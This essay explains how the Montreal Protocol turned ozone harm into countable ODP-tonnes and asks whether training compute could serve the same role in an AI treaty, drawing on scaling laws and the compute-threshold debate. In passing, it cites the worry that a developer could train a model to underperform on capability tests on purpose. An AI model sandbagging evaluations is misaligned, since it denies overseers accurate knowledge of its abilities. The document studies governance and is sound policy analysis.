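# Defining a countable controlled quantity for AI treaties, on the model of ozone-depletion potential

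## How the ozone treaty turned chemical harm into a number

A controlled quantity is the measured amount that a treaty limits and that its parties use to judge compliance. The *Montreal Protocol on substances that deplete the ozone layer*, signed on 16 September 1987, limits the production and consumption of listed industrial chemicals. Its controlled quantity is a weighted tonnage. Each party multiplies the tonnes of each listed chemical by a factor for how much ozone that chemical destroys, then adds up the results. Drafters of a treaty to limit artificial intelligence (AI) must decide what to count instead. Candidates include the AI chips that factories make, the AI chips installed in data centres, the computation that companies use to build and run AI systems, and computation weighted by the capability of those systems.

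Recent proposals for limits leave that choice open. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI developers agree on common limits, based on "perplexity and other measurements", and stay below them until they can better understand and monitor their models' behaviour. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) explains that perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, the basic unit of its data, and that a lower figure means better predictions. Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date for it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, supported the call and asked exactly what the limits are and how anyone would measure, test and enforce them.

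Some treaties ban a kind of thing outright, so their inspectors need a definition of it but no running total. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, cites one of these, the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, as a precedent for preventing the development of a dangerous technology. A treaty that permits a limited amount of an activity does need a total, and the ozone treaty shows in detail how governments have calculated one.

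### The chemicals and the limit

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Manufacturers put CFCs and similar compounds into aerosol sprays, foams, air conditioners and refrigerators (The Pulse of NH, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026). Halons, which are related compounds that also contain bromine, put out fires. Both kinds of gas are stable enough to drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine or bromine atoms. One freed atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules before another reaction removes it. Less ozone lets more ultraviolet radiation reach the ground, which raises the risk of skin cancer, cataracts and crop damage.

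The Protocol does not limit ozone loss itself, and recent measurements suggest that such a limit would be awkward. The Antarctic ozone hole of 2026 was the largest in a decade, at 10.5 million square miles on 18 September, while the hole of 2025 was the fifth smallest since 1992. Weather accounts for much of the difference, because an unusually large polar vortex prolonged the depletion in 2026. Paul Newman, a senior ozone scientist at the University of Maryland, estimated that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been as abundant as they were at their peak in 2000. A country that had stopped making CFCs decades ago would still have seen the damage grow from 2025 to 2026. The size of the hole also does not show how much each country's emissions contributed.

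Emissions would also have been hard to limit, because the gases escape from spray cans, old refrigerators and building foam, often years after they were produced. The negotiators instead limited production and a quantity the treaty calls consumption.

### Ozone-depletion potential

The listed chemicals differ in how much ozone a tonne of each destroys, so a plain sum of tonnes would misstate the harm. The treaty corrects for this with the ozone-depletion potential (ODP), which is the ozone destroyed by a given mass of a substance, relative to the same mass of CFC-11:

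ODP of substance X = ozone destroyed by 1 kg of X ÷ ozone destroyed by 1 kg of CFC-11

CFC-11 therefore has an ODP of exactly 1. One tonne of a substance multiplied by its ODP gives a figure in ODP-tonnes. Annex A of the original Protocol listed eight substances in two groups, with these weights:

| Group | Substance | ODP in 1987 | Tonnes that make up one ODP-tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (CFCs) | CFC-11 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
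| I | CFC-12 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| I | CFC-113 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| I | CFC-114 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| I | CFC-115 | 0.6 | 1.67 |
| II (halons) | halon-1211 | 3.0 | 0.33 |
| II | halon-1301 | 10.0 | 0.10 |
| II | halon-2402 | to be determined | – |

The treaty's definitions, in Article 1, do not include ozone-depletion potential. The negotiators listed the values in the annex and left the method for deriving them out of the treaty. A party reporting its production for compliance therefore has only tonnes to calculate or dispute. A footnote describes the values as estimates based on existing knowledge and provides for periodic review.

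The list was also usable before it was complete. Negotiators signed the treaty without a value for halon-2402. At their first meeting, held in Helsinki from 2 to 5 May 1989 (United Nations Environment Programme [UNEP], *Report of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*, 1989), the parties accepted a value of 6.0 by consensus (UNEP, *Decision I/9*). The delay did little harm, since the first limit on halons was to begin only about three years after the treaty entered into force.

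The parties later added chemicals whose weights scientists knew less well. Annex C of the amended *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) includes the hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), most of which have far lower weights than CFCs. Some entries are single values calculated from laboratory measurements, such as the ODP of 0.055 for HCFC-22. Others are ranges, such as 0.03 to 0.52 for HCFC-235, because one entry covers several isomers, molecules with the same atoms in different arrangements. The parties must use the highest value in a range, so HCFC-235 counts at 0.52 even though some of its isomers may do a small fraction of that damage. This rule is cautious and gives every party the same number.

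### What counts as production and consumption

Three definitions in Article 1 fix what a party has to measure.

A controlled substance is a chemical listed in the annex, whether alone or in a mixture. The definition excludes chemicals inside a manufactured product, unless the product is only a container for transport or storage. Shipping a cylinder of CFC-12 across a border therefore counts as an export of CFC-12, but shipping a refrigerator with CFC-12 in its cooling circuit does not. The gas in the refrigerator still counts toward the total of the country that made or imported it before filling the refrigerator.

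The 1987 text defines production as the amount produced minus the amount destroyed by technologies that the parties have approved. The amended definition also subtracts feedstock, meaning a controlled chemical that a factory uses up entirely in making another, and excludes recycled material.

The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so it measures new supply to a country in a given year rather than use. If a firm makes 100 tonnes of CFC-12 and stores it in a warehouse, those 100 tonnes count as consumption in the year of manufacture. Installing the gas five years later adds nothing to the count, and neither does a leak five years after that. The total is therefore a leading indicator of harm. Most of what a country consumes in this sense eventually reaches the air, unless someone captures and destroys it.

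Article 3 turns these definitions into a single figure, the calculated level. UNEP's *Article 3* reproduces the procedure of 1987, which a party follows separately for each group of substances:

1. Multiply the year's production of each substance in the group by its ODP, and add the results. The sum is the calculated level of production.
2. Do the same for imports, and again for exports.
3. Add production and imports, and subtract exports. The result is the calculated level of consumption.

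A party's production is P = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + …, where m is the tonnes of each substance and w is the weight the treaty assigns it. Its consumption is C = P + I − E, where I and E are its weighted imports and exports. Since 1 January 1993, a party may no longer subtract exports to countries outside the treaty. For one newer family of gases, the parties calculate in CO2-equivalents instead, under a second paragraph in the current version of UNEP's *Article 3*.

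Governments supply the raw figures under Article 7, which requires each party to report its production, imports and exports within nine months of the end of each year, and its 1986 figures, or the best possible estimates, within three months of joining. According to *Ozone Depleting Potential (ODP) of Refrigerants* (2016), a fact sheet from UNEP's OzonAction branch, these data are the basis for each party's official production and consumption levels.

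### A worked example

Suppose a country makes 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and 500 tonnes of CFC-113 in the baseline year, the past year used to compute each party's permitted amount under the treaty. That year it also imports 200 tonnes of CFC-12 and exports 300 tonnes of CFC-11.

| Entry | Tonnes | ODP | ODP-tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production of CFC-11 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| Production of CFC-113 | 500 | 0.8 | 400 |
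| Imports of CFC-12 | 200 | 1.0 | 200 |
| Exports of CFC-11 | 300 | 1.0 | 300 |

Its calculated level of production is 1,000 + 400 = 1,400 ODP-tonnes. Its calculated level of consumption is 1,400 + 200 − 300 = 1,300 ODP-tonnes.

The limits are percentages of these figures. The 1987 text froze the consumption of CFCs at the baseline, then required a cut to 80 per cent from July 1993 and to 50 per cent from July 1998, which for this country means 1,040 and then 650 ODP-tonnes. The parties later amended the Protocol to lower the limit to 25 per cent from January 1994, or 325 ODP-tonnes of consumption and 350 of production, and to zero, with some exceptions, from 1996.

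The country decides how to fill its 325 ODP-tonnes. It could supply its market with 325 tonnes of CFC-11, about 406 tonnes of CFC-113, or a mix of 125 tonnes of CFC-11 and 250 tonnes of CFC-113. If the weights are right, each option does the same damage to the ozone layer, so the government can leave the choice to the industries that find one chemical harder to replace than another.

If the country repeated the same production and trade in a later year but sold the 300 tonnes to a state outside the treaty, it could not subtract them under the exception for exports. Its consumption would then be 1,600 ODP-tonnes instead of 1,300.

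The negotiators also used the calculated level for other purposes. Under the 1987 text, a developing country could delay compliance by ten years if its consumption was below 0.3 kilograms per person. The country in the example would meet that condition with a population of more than about 4.3 million. Parties that wanted to stop the 50 per cent cut needed a two-thirds majority that also represented at least two-thirds of the parties' total calculated consumption of CFCs. Once a treaty has an agreed total for each country, its drafters can use those totals to sort countries and weight votes, which gives governments further reasons to care how large their totals are.

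### Separate baskets

Article 3 has each party calculate its levels group by group, and Article 2 sets a separate limit for each group. A party may make less of one CFC and more of another as long as the weighted total for CFCs stays under the limit. It may do the same among the halons, but it may not offset extra halons with a deeper cut in CFCs.

Under a single basket, a country could have given up 10 tonnes of CFC-11 and made one more tonne of halon-1301, which has an ODP of 10, with no change in its total. Separate baskets rule out that exchange, and each group has to fall on its own schedule. The restriction also applies between countries. Under Article 2 of the amended text, one party may transfer part of its production allowance to another, as long as their combined production in each group stays within that group's limits.

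Baskets also determine how much the weights matter. The amended treaty puts carbon tetrachloride alone in its basket, with an ODP of 1.1. A limit of 25 per cent of the baseline requires that 1.1 × (this year's tonnes) be no more than 0.25 × 1.1 × (baseline tonnes), and the 1.1 cancels. Scientists could have misjudged the weight by a factor of five without changing what any party had to do under that limit. In a basket with several substances, the weights do affect the outcome, because they set the rate at which a party may exchange one substance for another. The weights of the original CFCs ran only from 0.6 to 1.0, so that rate was never far from one to one. The two halons given a value in 1987 had weights of 3 and 10, so errors there could have mattered more. Treaty drafters can rely less on uncertain weights by keeping unlike things in separate baskets, but this gives the parties less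 freedom to choose the cheapest reductions.

### What made the number usable

The calculation depends on ODP-tonnes being additive. An official can add the output of two factories, or of two countries, and get a meaningful total. The thousandth tonne counts the same as the first. Without this property, parties could not calculate national totals, express them as percentages of a baseline or transfer production to one another.

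A molecule of CFC-11 is the same whoever makes it. The annex identifies each substance by its chemical formula, so the substance's ozone-depletion weight does not depend on the manufacturer's skill, the plant's age or the buyer's purpose. This makes 100 tonnes of CFC-11 reported by one country equivalent to 100 tonnes reported by another.

Scientists derive a gas's ODP from laboratory measurements and calculations. Regulators can then estimate the damage from production records alone, before the gas is released. If they had needed to observe each batch's effect on the stratosphere first, the limit would have come too late for that batch.

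The fourth advantage is that counting production at factories and trade at borders required records from a manageable number of places. Relatively few chemical plants made the substances, while users in homes, vehicles and workshops around the world released them. Many parties had no production to report, so they needed only customs data.

Perplexity, the measure in Pachocki's proposal, has only some of these properties. Few companies train the most powerful models, so there are few places to inspect, and a company can measure perplexity before it releases a model. But governments cannot add perplexities together as they add ODP-tonnes, so a country with two models has no meaningful total. Perplexity also depends on the text that the model has to predict. OpenAI has published values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, on a logarithmic version of the scale. Exame's *Cientista-chefe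 da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that both come from tests on a fixed sample of the company's internal code, which another developer would need to reproduce them. Exame adds that developers use different data, and that later stages of training can make a model more capable without changing the perplexity measured at the first stage. If developers agreed on a common test, perplexity might still be used to limit individual models, though not a country's total.

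### Terms for counting computation

Computation can be added up, which is one reason it appears in many proposals for AI treaties. A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, together with the rules for combining them with an input. Training sets the parameters by adjusting them over many examples. Post-training then adjusts them further, for instance so that the model follows instructions or works through problems in steps. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request or carry out a task. All three consist mostly of multiplications and additions, which developers run on AI chips, processors that perform a great many such operations at once.

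FLOP (floating-point operations) counts the arithmetic operations performed, and FLOP/s is the rate at which hardware performs them. A chip that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a full day performs 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and ten thousand such chips running for a hundred days perform 8.64 × 10²⁵. In practice, chips run below their maximum rate, so they perform fewer operations than their specifications imply. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation an IAEA for AI an NPT for AI*, describes frontier AI as the models that are the largest yet in training compute, data, parameter count and cost.

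The word "compute" covers both the operations performed, measured in FLOP, and the hardware capacity to perform them, measured in FLOP/s. FLOP corresponds to the tonnes a chemical plant produces, and FLOP/s to the plant's capacity. The Montreal Protocol limits the tonnes produced but not the plant's capacity.

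## Testing whether compute tracks the harm

Limiting a counted quantity reduces harm only if the harm falls when the quantity does. In the ozone treaty, the quantity is a weighted tonnage of chemicals, and the harm is the extra ultraviolet radiation that reaches the ground. In proposals for AI treaties, the quantity is most often training compute, the number of operations a developer uses to train a model. The harms that concern drafters are catastrophes such as an engineered pandemic, a crippling cyberattack or the loss of human control over AI systems.

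### Two causal chains

Several steps separate the quantity from the harm in each case:

| Ozone | Evidence in 1987 | AI | Evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC emissions put chlorine in the stratosphere | Air samples and models of air movement | More training compute lowers a model's prediction error | Curves fitted to many training runs |
| Chlorine destroys ozone | Laboratory reaction rates and computer models, which had missed the Antarctic hole | Lower prediction error makes a model more capable in general | Test scores, which vary with the task and the training data |
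| Less ozone lets through more ultraviolet | Physics of how ozone absorbs light | A more capable model gains particular dangerous abilities | Tests of finished models and short-range forecasts |
| More ultraviolet causes skin cancer and crop damage | Medical and agricultural studies | Dangerous abilities lead to a catastrophe | Expert judgement |

By 1987 scientists had a quantitative model for every step in the ozone case, although the model of ozone destruction had a serious gap. For example, they expected a 1 per cent loss of ozone to let in about 2 per cent more of the damaging ultraviolet. For AI, only the step from compute to prediction error has a comparable model.

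*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) says that training compute correlates with loss (the measure of a model's prediction error), loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. Because none of these correlations is perfect, it calls training compute a "very crude proxy for risk". In a simple chain where each quantity depends only on the one before it, the correlations multiply. Nobody has measured a correlation with catastrophic risk, but as a hypothetical example, if each of the three correlations were 0.8, which is strong, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.51.

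The step from dangerous abilities to catastrophe depends least on anything a developer could count. Heim and Koessler say it depends not only on capability but also on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, how numerous and skilled malicious actors are, and how well institutions cope with emergencies. Two models with the same training compute and the same abilities could therefore pose quite different risks in different countries or years.

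### What scientists knew in September 1987

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published the theory of CFC damage in 1974. They argued that each chlorine atom freed from a CFC molecule would destroy ozone in a repeating cycle:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the cycle unchanged and can start again. Laboratories could measure how fast each reaction runs, and modellers combined those rates with estimates of air movement to calculate how much ozone a given emission would destroy. They derived the ozone-depletion potentials from the same calculations.

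The forecasts changed as chemists kept revising the reaction rates. The US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss of ozone from continued CFC emissions at about 16.5 per cent in 1979, 5 to 9 per cent in 1982 and 2 to 4 per cent in 1984.

Then, in May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third. No model had predicted this. Some scientists blamed chlorine reactions on icy clouds. Others proposed that ozone-poor air was rising from below, or that a peak in solar activity had produced nitrogen compounds that destroy ozone. In August and September 1987, research aircraft flew into the ozone hole from Punta Arenas, Chile, to test these explanations. On 16 September, the day governments signed the Protocol in Montreal, one flight recorded chlorine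 monoxide (the ClO in the cycle above) rising sharply where ozone fell.

The negotiators agreed on the list of substances, their weights and the first cuts before scientists had established what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. In March 1988, an international scientific panel attributed the hole mainly to chlorine from human sources, and the parties later replaced the 50 per cent cut with a phase-out.

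### How much certainty a counted quantity needs

The drafters of the 1987 Montreal Protocol could compare and count CFCs without knowing the total ozone loss, forecasts of which had changed several-fold in five years. They needed good reason to think that CFCs carry chlorine to the stratosphere and that chlorine destroys ozone there, as well as a rough comparison of one gas with another. An ozone-depletion potential is a ratio between two gases, so an error that affects both by the same factor cancels out. If a corrected reaction rate halves the calculated damage from both CFC-113 and CFC-11, the weight of CFC-113 stays at 0.8. The expected total loss mattered more for deciding how deep the cuts should be.

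Drafters of an AI treaty could likewise count operations without knowing the probability of a catastrophe. But they need to know that reducing the count would make dangerous systems less likely, and a correlation alone cannot establish this. The number of lawyers at an AI company probably rises with the capability of its models, but limiting the number of lawyers would not make the models weaker. The causal case for compute is much stronger because, as Heim and Koessler point out, a developer who keeps the same model design and training method but uses less compute will generally get a less capable model.

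An AI developer can also change its methods and get a better model from the same number of operations. This is where the comparison with ozone is weakest, because a chemical company cannot change how destructive a tonne of CFC-11 is by running its plant differently. The relation between compute and capability holds only for particular methods at a particular time, so drafters would have to keep checking it.

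### What scaling laws predict

The relation between compute and loss is the best-supported part of the AI chain. Researchers call it a scaling law, a name that *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) traces to a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues. In its simplest form the law is a power law:

L = a × C^(−b)

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to past training runs. Kaplan and colleagues found a value of about 0.05 for b. With that value, ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, and a thousand times as much multiplies it by about 0.71. Each further 11 per cent reduction therefore requires ten times as much compute as the last. Perplexity, the measure in Pachocki's proposal, is the same loss on a different scale.

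The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says this regularity has held across six orders of magnitude of model size, but warns that it is an observed pattern that could break down at larger scales. A developer can use it to forecast a planned model's loss quite accurately before paying to train it.

Forecasting what the model will be able to do is harder. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found that when the mix of training data is fixed, models that reach the same loss tend to have similar abilities, even when they differ in size or design. But the relationship between loss and ability varies greatly from task to task, and on some tasks performance does not improve steadily as loss falls. Rival companies also use different mixes of data, so equal loss would not guarantee equal ability across the parties to a treaty. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*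 (2026) cites evidence that accuracy on particular tasks often follows a simple power law in compute in controlled experiments, but adds that post-training can shift performance substantially without any change in pre-training compute.

Some abilities also seem to appear suddenly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and performance then jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP, as Pistillo and co-authors recount in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Critics of the idea reply that such jumps come from the way researchers score the test. Suppose a task has ten steps and counts as a success only if the model gets every step right. If the steps are independent, steady progress on each one produces a late, steep rise in the score:

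| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The underlying skill in this example improves gradually, but that only partly reassures a regulator, because many dangers are also all-or-nothing. Someone who wants to make a pathogen needs the whole procedure to work, and getting nine steps out of ten right may produce nothing. A regulator who saw a success rate of 0.1 per cent could easily conclude that the model lacked the ability.

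Researchers have made some progress in forecasting such thresholds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a method by Snell and colleagues that uses small models to predict whether an ability will have emerged in models trained with up to four times as much compute. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year when Heim and Koessler wrote, so the method would have given about a year's warning. Researchers must also know which ability to look for. Average loss is a poor guide to rare events too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a model whose average performance improves smoothly may still fail catastrophically in unusual cases.

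### Compute and capability in recent models

Within a single family of models, more compute usually brings more capability. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months in 2024, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Because the releases were so close together, differences in training method were probably small. The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, used these models to estimate how test scores rise with compute and to predict how much better OpenAI's GPT-4.5 should be than GPT-4, assuming GPT-4.5 used ten times the compute. GPT-4.5 performed about as well as predicted, or slightly better. The analysis is informal and relies on an outside estimate of OpenAI's compute.

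The pattern once held across companies too. The Transformer article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published when GPT-4 was a leading model, observed that the most advanced language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, although smaller models sometimes beat larger ones.

GPT-5 broke that pattern in 2025. It outperformed GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor, on many useful tasks, including coding. But the research organisation Epoch AI estimated in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5 probably used less training compute. Earlier generations of GPT had each used about 100 times as much as the one before.

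Epoch AI's explanation is that developers changed how they divided compute between the stages of training. They used to spend about 100 times as much on pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, as on post-training. Around September 2024, they found post-training methods that teach models to reason through problems and could replace roughly nine-tenths of the pre-training without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could match the result by cutting only pre-training, to $20 million. Epoch AI describes the tenfold saving as a rough estimate from limited data. OpenAI probably lacked the time and the experimental results to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5.

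GPT-4.5 was a disappointment. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. OpenAI later discontinued the model, although its technical improvements were consistent with the scaling laws, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Whether compute tracks capability depends on which compute a treaty counts. Epoch AI's comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI probably used more total compute, including experiments, to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. Its projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 is therefore evidence against using the final run's compute to predict capability, but a count of all the compute used in development would probably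 have risen along with capability.

Epoch AI expected the older trend to return, with GPT-6 probably using more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing a GPT-6 model in September 2026, but there appear to be no public estimates of training compute for it or for the other leading closed models of 2026, whose developers keep their parameters private. Outsiders therefore cannot check the forecast or tell whether compute still ranks the best models correctly. To find out, parties to a treaty would have to require developers to report their training compute.

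### The dispute over compute as a proxy for risk

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024), which later critics have built on, criticized a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, and the European Union's AI Act. Both gave extra duties to developers of models above a fixed amount of training compute. Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing fast, that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, and that no government had justified the number it chose. She pointed to a public leaderboard on which small models increasingly beat much larger ones. For example, Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion.

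The leaderboard is weaker evidence against compute than it looks, because Hooker sorted the models by parameter count, and training compute also depends on the amount of data. A common approximation is six operations per parameter for each token of training data. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The developers of Falcon 180B used 3.5 trillion, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁴. Llama had only 4 per cent of Falcon's parameters but used 19 per cent of its compute. The objection still holds, because Llama scored higher with less compute, but the gap in compute is much smaller than the gap in parameters.

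Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, updated the criticism with the example of OpenAI's o1, a model released in September 2024 that reasons before it answers. Its small version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models in mathematics and coding, but almost certainly used too little training compute to fall under a bill that California's governor vetoed later that month. Such models also perform better when they use more compute while running, and Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, warns that this could make a model trained below a threshold as capable as models above it.

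Ball and Ramakrishnan accept proxies in principle, because the law uses them all the time, and they concede that nobody has found a better technical measure of a model's danger. They would instead regulate large developers as companies, applying the rules to any whose yearly spending on AI research, or on compute, passes a set amount. This test would have covered OpenAI when it made GPT-5, regardless of the size of the final training run.

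Heim and Koessler replied to Hooker that she had misjudged the purpose of the thresholds. They agree that compute is a crude proxy and recommend it only as an "initial filter" to pick out the models that regulators should examine further. Compute suits that purpose because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and an outside party such as a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model. Tests of the finished model would then determine which safeguards it needs. Pistillo and co-authors largely agree. They accept that capability tests correspond more closely to risk, but observe that evaluators have no standard methods, that a test can rarely prove that a model lacks an ability, and that a developer could train a model to score badly on purpose.

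This defence does not carry over easily to a treaty that caps compute. If a filter catches a harmless model, the developer has to pay for some tests, whereas a cap prevents anyone from building it. A dangerous model that falls below either threshold escapes scrutiny, unless the treaty also provides for tests below the cap. Heim and Koessler themselves recommend pairing cruder proxies with less burdensome and less final requirements, and a ban on larger training runs is about as burdensome and final as a requirement can be.

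The case for a cap has to rest on different grounds, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer some in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that AI much smarter than people would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. They would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can confidently predict a new model's capabilities before training it. They think waiting for test results would be too late, because once a dangerous model exists, governments must control its use as well as the training of others. Governments can measure compute in advance, so the draft agreement caps it slightly below the level of models near the state of the art in August 2025, to leave a margin for error. The draft also restricts research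 into better algorithms.

Anthony Aguirre acknowledges that the link between compute and harm is weak. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Keep the Future Human, he calls compute "a proxy for capability, which is then a proxy for risk". He still proposes hard caps on the compute that goes into a model and on the speed at which it runs, because governments can measure and verify both. He thinks these caps could prevent a runaway to superintelligence but are unlikely to stop a system powerful enough to disrupt society unless they are quite low. His plan therefore adds legal liability and licensing based on evidence of safety.

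MIRI's argument is strong against limits that wait for a capability test. It does less to show that compute is a good measure, because the lack of an alternative does not make a proxy more accurate. Drafters can compensate for a poor proxy by lowering the ceiling, but that also bans the training of more models that are harmless. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends mainly on how likely a catastrophe is, and experts disagree widely about that.

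### Harm that adds up and harm from a single run

Even if each model's danger could be measured accurately, it would still be unclear whether a treaty should add the measurements together. Ozone damage is close to additive. A thousand plants that each release a tonne of CFC-11 do about the same damage as one plant that releases a thousand tonnes, so a national total captures the harm. The risk of an AI catastrophe may instead depend on the single most capable system. Scher and colleagues argue that if anyone anywhere created a superintelligence, it would threaten everyone. On that view, a thousand weaker models would not pose the same danger as one much stronger model.

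Suppose two countries each use 10²⁷ FLOP for training in a year. Country A spends it all on one run. Country B carries out a thousand runs of 10²⁴ FLOP each. Their national totals are identical. Now suppose that the chance of a run producing a catastrophic model is small and proportional to C^s, where C is the compute of the run and s describes how steeply danger rises with it. If the runs are independent, the risk in Country B relative to Country A is approximately:

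1,000 × (1/1,000)^s

| Value of s | Meaning | Risk in Country B compared with Country A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Danger rises more slowly than compute | About 32 times as high |
| 1 | Danger rises in proportion to compute | The same |
| 2 | Danger rises with the square of compute | One-thousandth |
| 3 | Danger rises with the cube of compute | One-millionth |

A national total is the right measure only when s equals 1, as it roughly does for CFCs. Nobody has measured s for AI, and it need not be constant. MIRI's argument implies that danger rises steeply with compute, perhaps from almost none below some level to a great deal above it. If so, Country A is far more dangerous than Country B, and the treaty's main figure would not show the difference.

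Halving both totals would help little. Country A could still carry out a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while Country B would have to give up 500 small runs that posed almost no risk. To prevent any run above 10²⁵ FLOP with a national total alone, the drafters would have to set the total at 10²⁵, which would leave Country B only ten of its thousand runs. A ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP on each run would stop Country A's project without affecting Country B's runs.

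Transfers between countries raise a related difficulty. When one party to the Montreal Protocol transfers some of its allowance to another, the ozone layer is no worse off. But if ten countries pooled AI allowances of 10²⁶ FLOP each, they could do a single run of 10²⁷ FLOP without changing their combined total. Countries outside the treaty also matter more than they do under the Montreal Protocol. A small CFC producer that refused to join would do little damage, but if MIRI is right, a single run outside an AI treaty could defeat the treaty's purpose.

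The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which Scher and colleagues cite, is a precedent for limiting the size of each event. It capped each underground nuclear test by the United States and the Soviet Union at 150 kilotons. A rule of this kind needs much less accounting than the ozone treaty, because the parties would not have to add up national totals, choose a baseline year or subtract exports. But they would have to agree on what counts as one run, while chemical regulators never had to decide what counts as a tonne of CFC-11.

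Other harms do grow with total compute. Once a developer has trained a model, it can run as many copies at once as the available hardware allows. If one copy needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, hardware that delivers 10²¹ FLOP/s can run a million. Pistillo and co-authors give cyberattacks, manipulation of financial markets and personalised disinformation as examples of misuse that becomes easier with more copies. A ceiling on training runs would do little to prevent this, because a country could train one permitted model and run it on every chip it has. For these harms, the total compute used for inference is closer to the ozone treaty's tonnage, though a million copies that send advertisements count the same as a million that attack computer networks.

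Large numbers of agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, may also make it hard to tell one system from many. A thousand agents that share their work might achieve something that none of them could alone. Aguirre allows for this by applying his speed limit to a whole AI system, which he defines to include connected models and other software.

A treaty could limit both the size of each unit and the combined total. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited each capital ship to 35,000 tons and also limited the combined tonnage of each navy's capital ships, since either an oversized ship or a very large fleet could upset the balance of power.

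Small specialised models could escape both limits. Researchers reversed the goal of MegaSyn, a drug-design program, so that it looked for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. Pistillo and co-authors report that in under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons agents and new compounds that it predicted would be as deadly or deadlier. Drafters could set a separate, lower limit for biological and chemical models, much as the ozone treaty limits halons separately. However, Pistillo and co-authors caution that some of these models need so little compute that limiting it may not be practical.

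## Choosing where to count: chip production, chip stocks or compute use

Officials could have measured CFCs when a factory made them, when a country acquired them or when the gas escaped. For an AI treaty, they could count chips as they leave the factory, chips installed in data centres, or the computation those chips perform. Counting at a later stage measures something closer to the harm, but it usually requires officials to inspect more places and see more of what companies keep secret.

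### Why the ozone treaty did not count emissions

In the 1980s only five companies made CFCs in the United States, and one of them, DuPont, supplied about a quarter of the world market. The gas escaped from too many products for any government to meter. Governments would have had to estimate emissions by multiplying past production by an assumed leakage rate for each kind of product, and they would have argued about the rates as well as the tonnes.

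The delay between production and emission also varies widely. A spray can usually releases its gas within a year or so. A refrigerator can hold its coolant for a decade or more, and insulating foam can hold gas for several decades. Specialists call the amount held in products and equipment the bank:

bank next year = bank this year + new gas put into products − emissions − gas destroyed

Suppose a country has a bank of 20,000 tonnes that leaks 5 per cent a year, and it stops all production. It emits 1,000 tonnes in the first year, about 600 a year after a decade, and about 215 a year after thirty years. Under an emissions limit, this country could be in breach decades after it closed its plants, while a country that had just filled a million new refrigerators would report almost no emissions. The Protocol sets no limit on leaks from the bank, but its production limits still work eventually,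 because a bank that receives no new gas can only release what it already holds.

### The dispute over production and consumption

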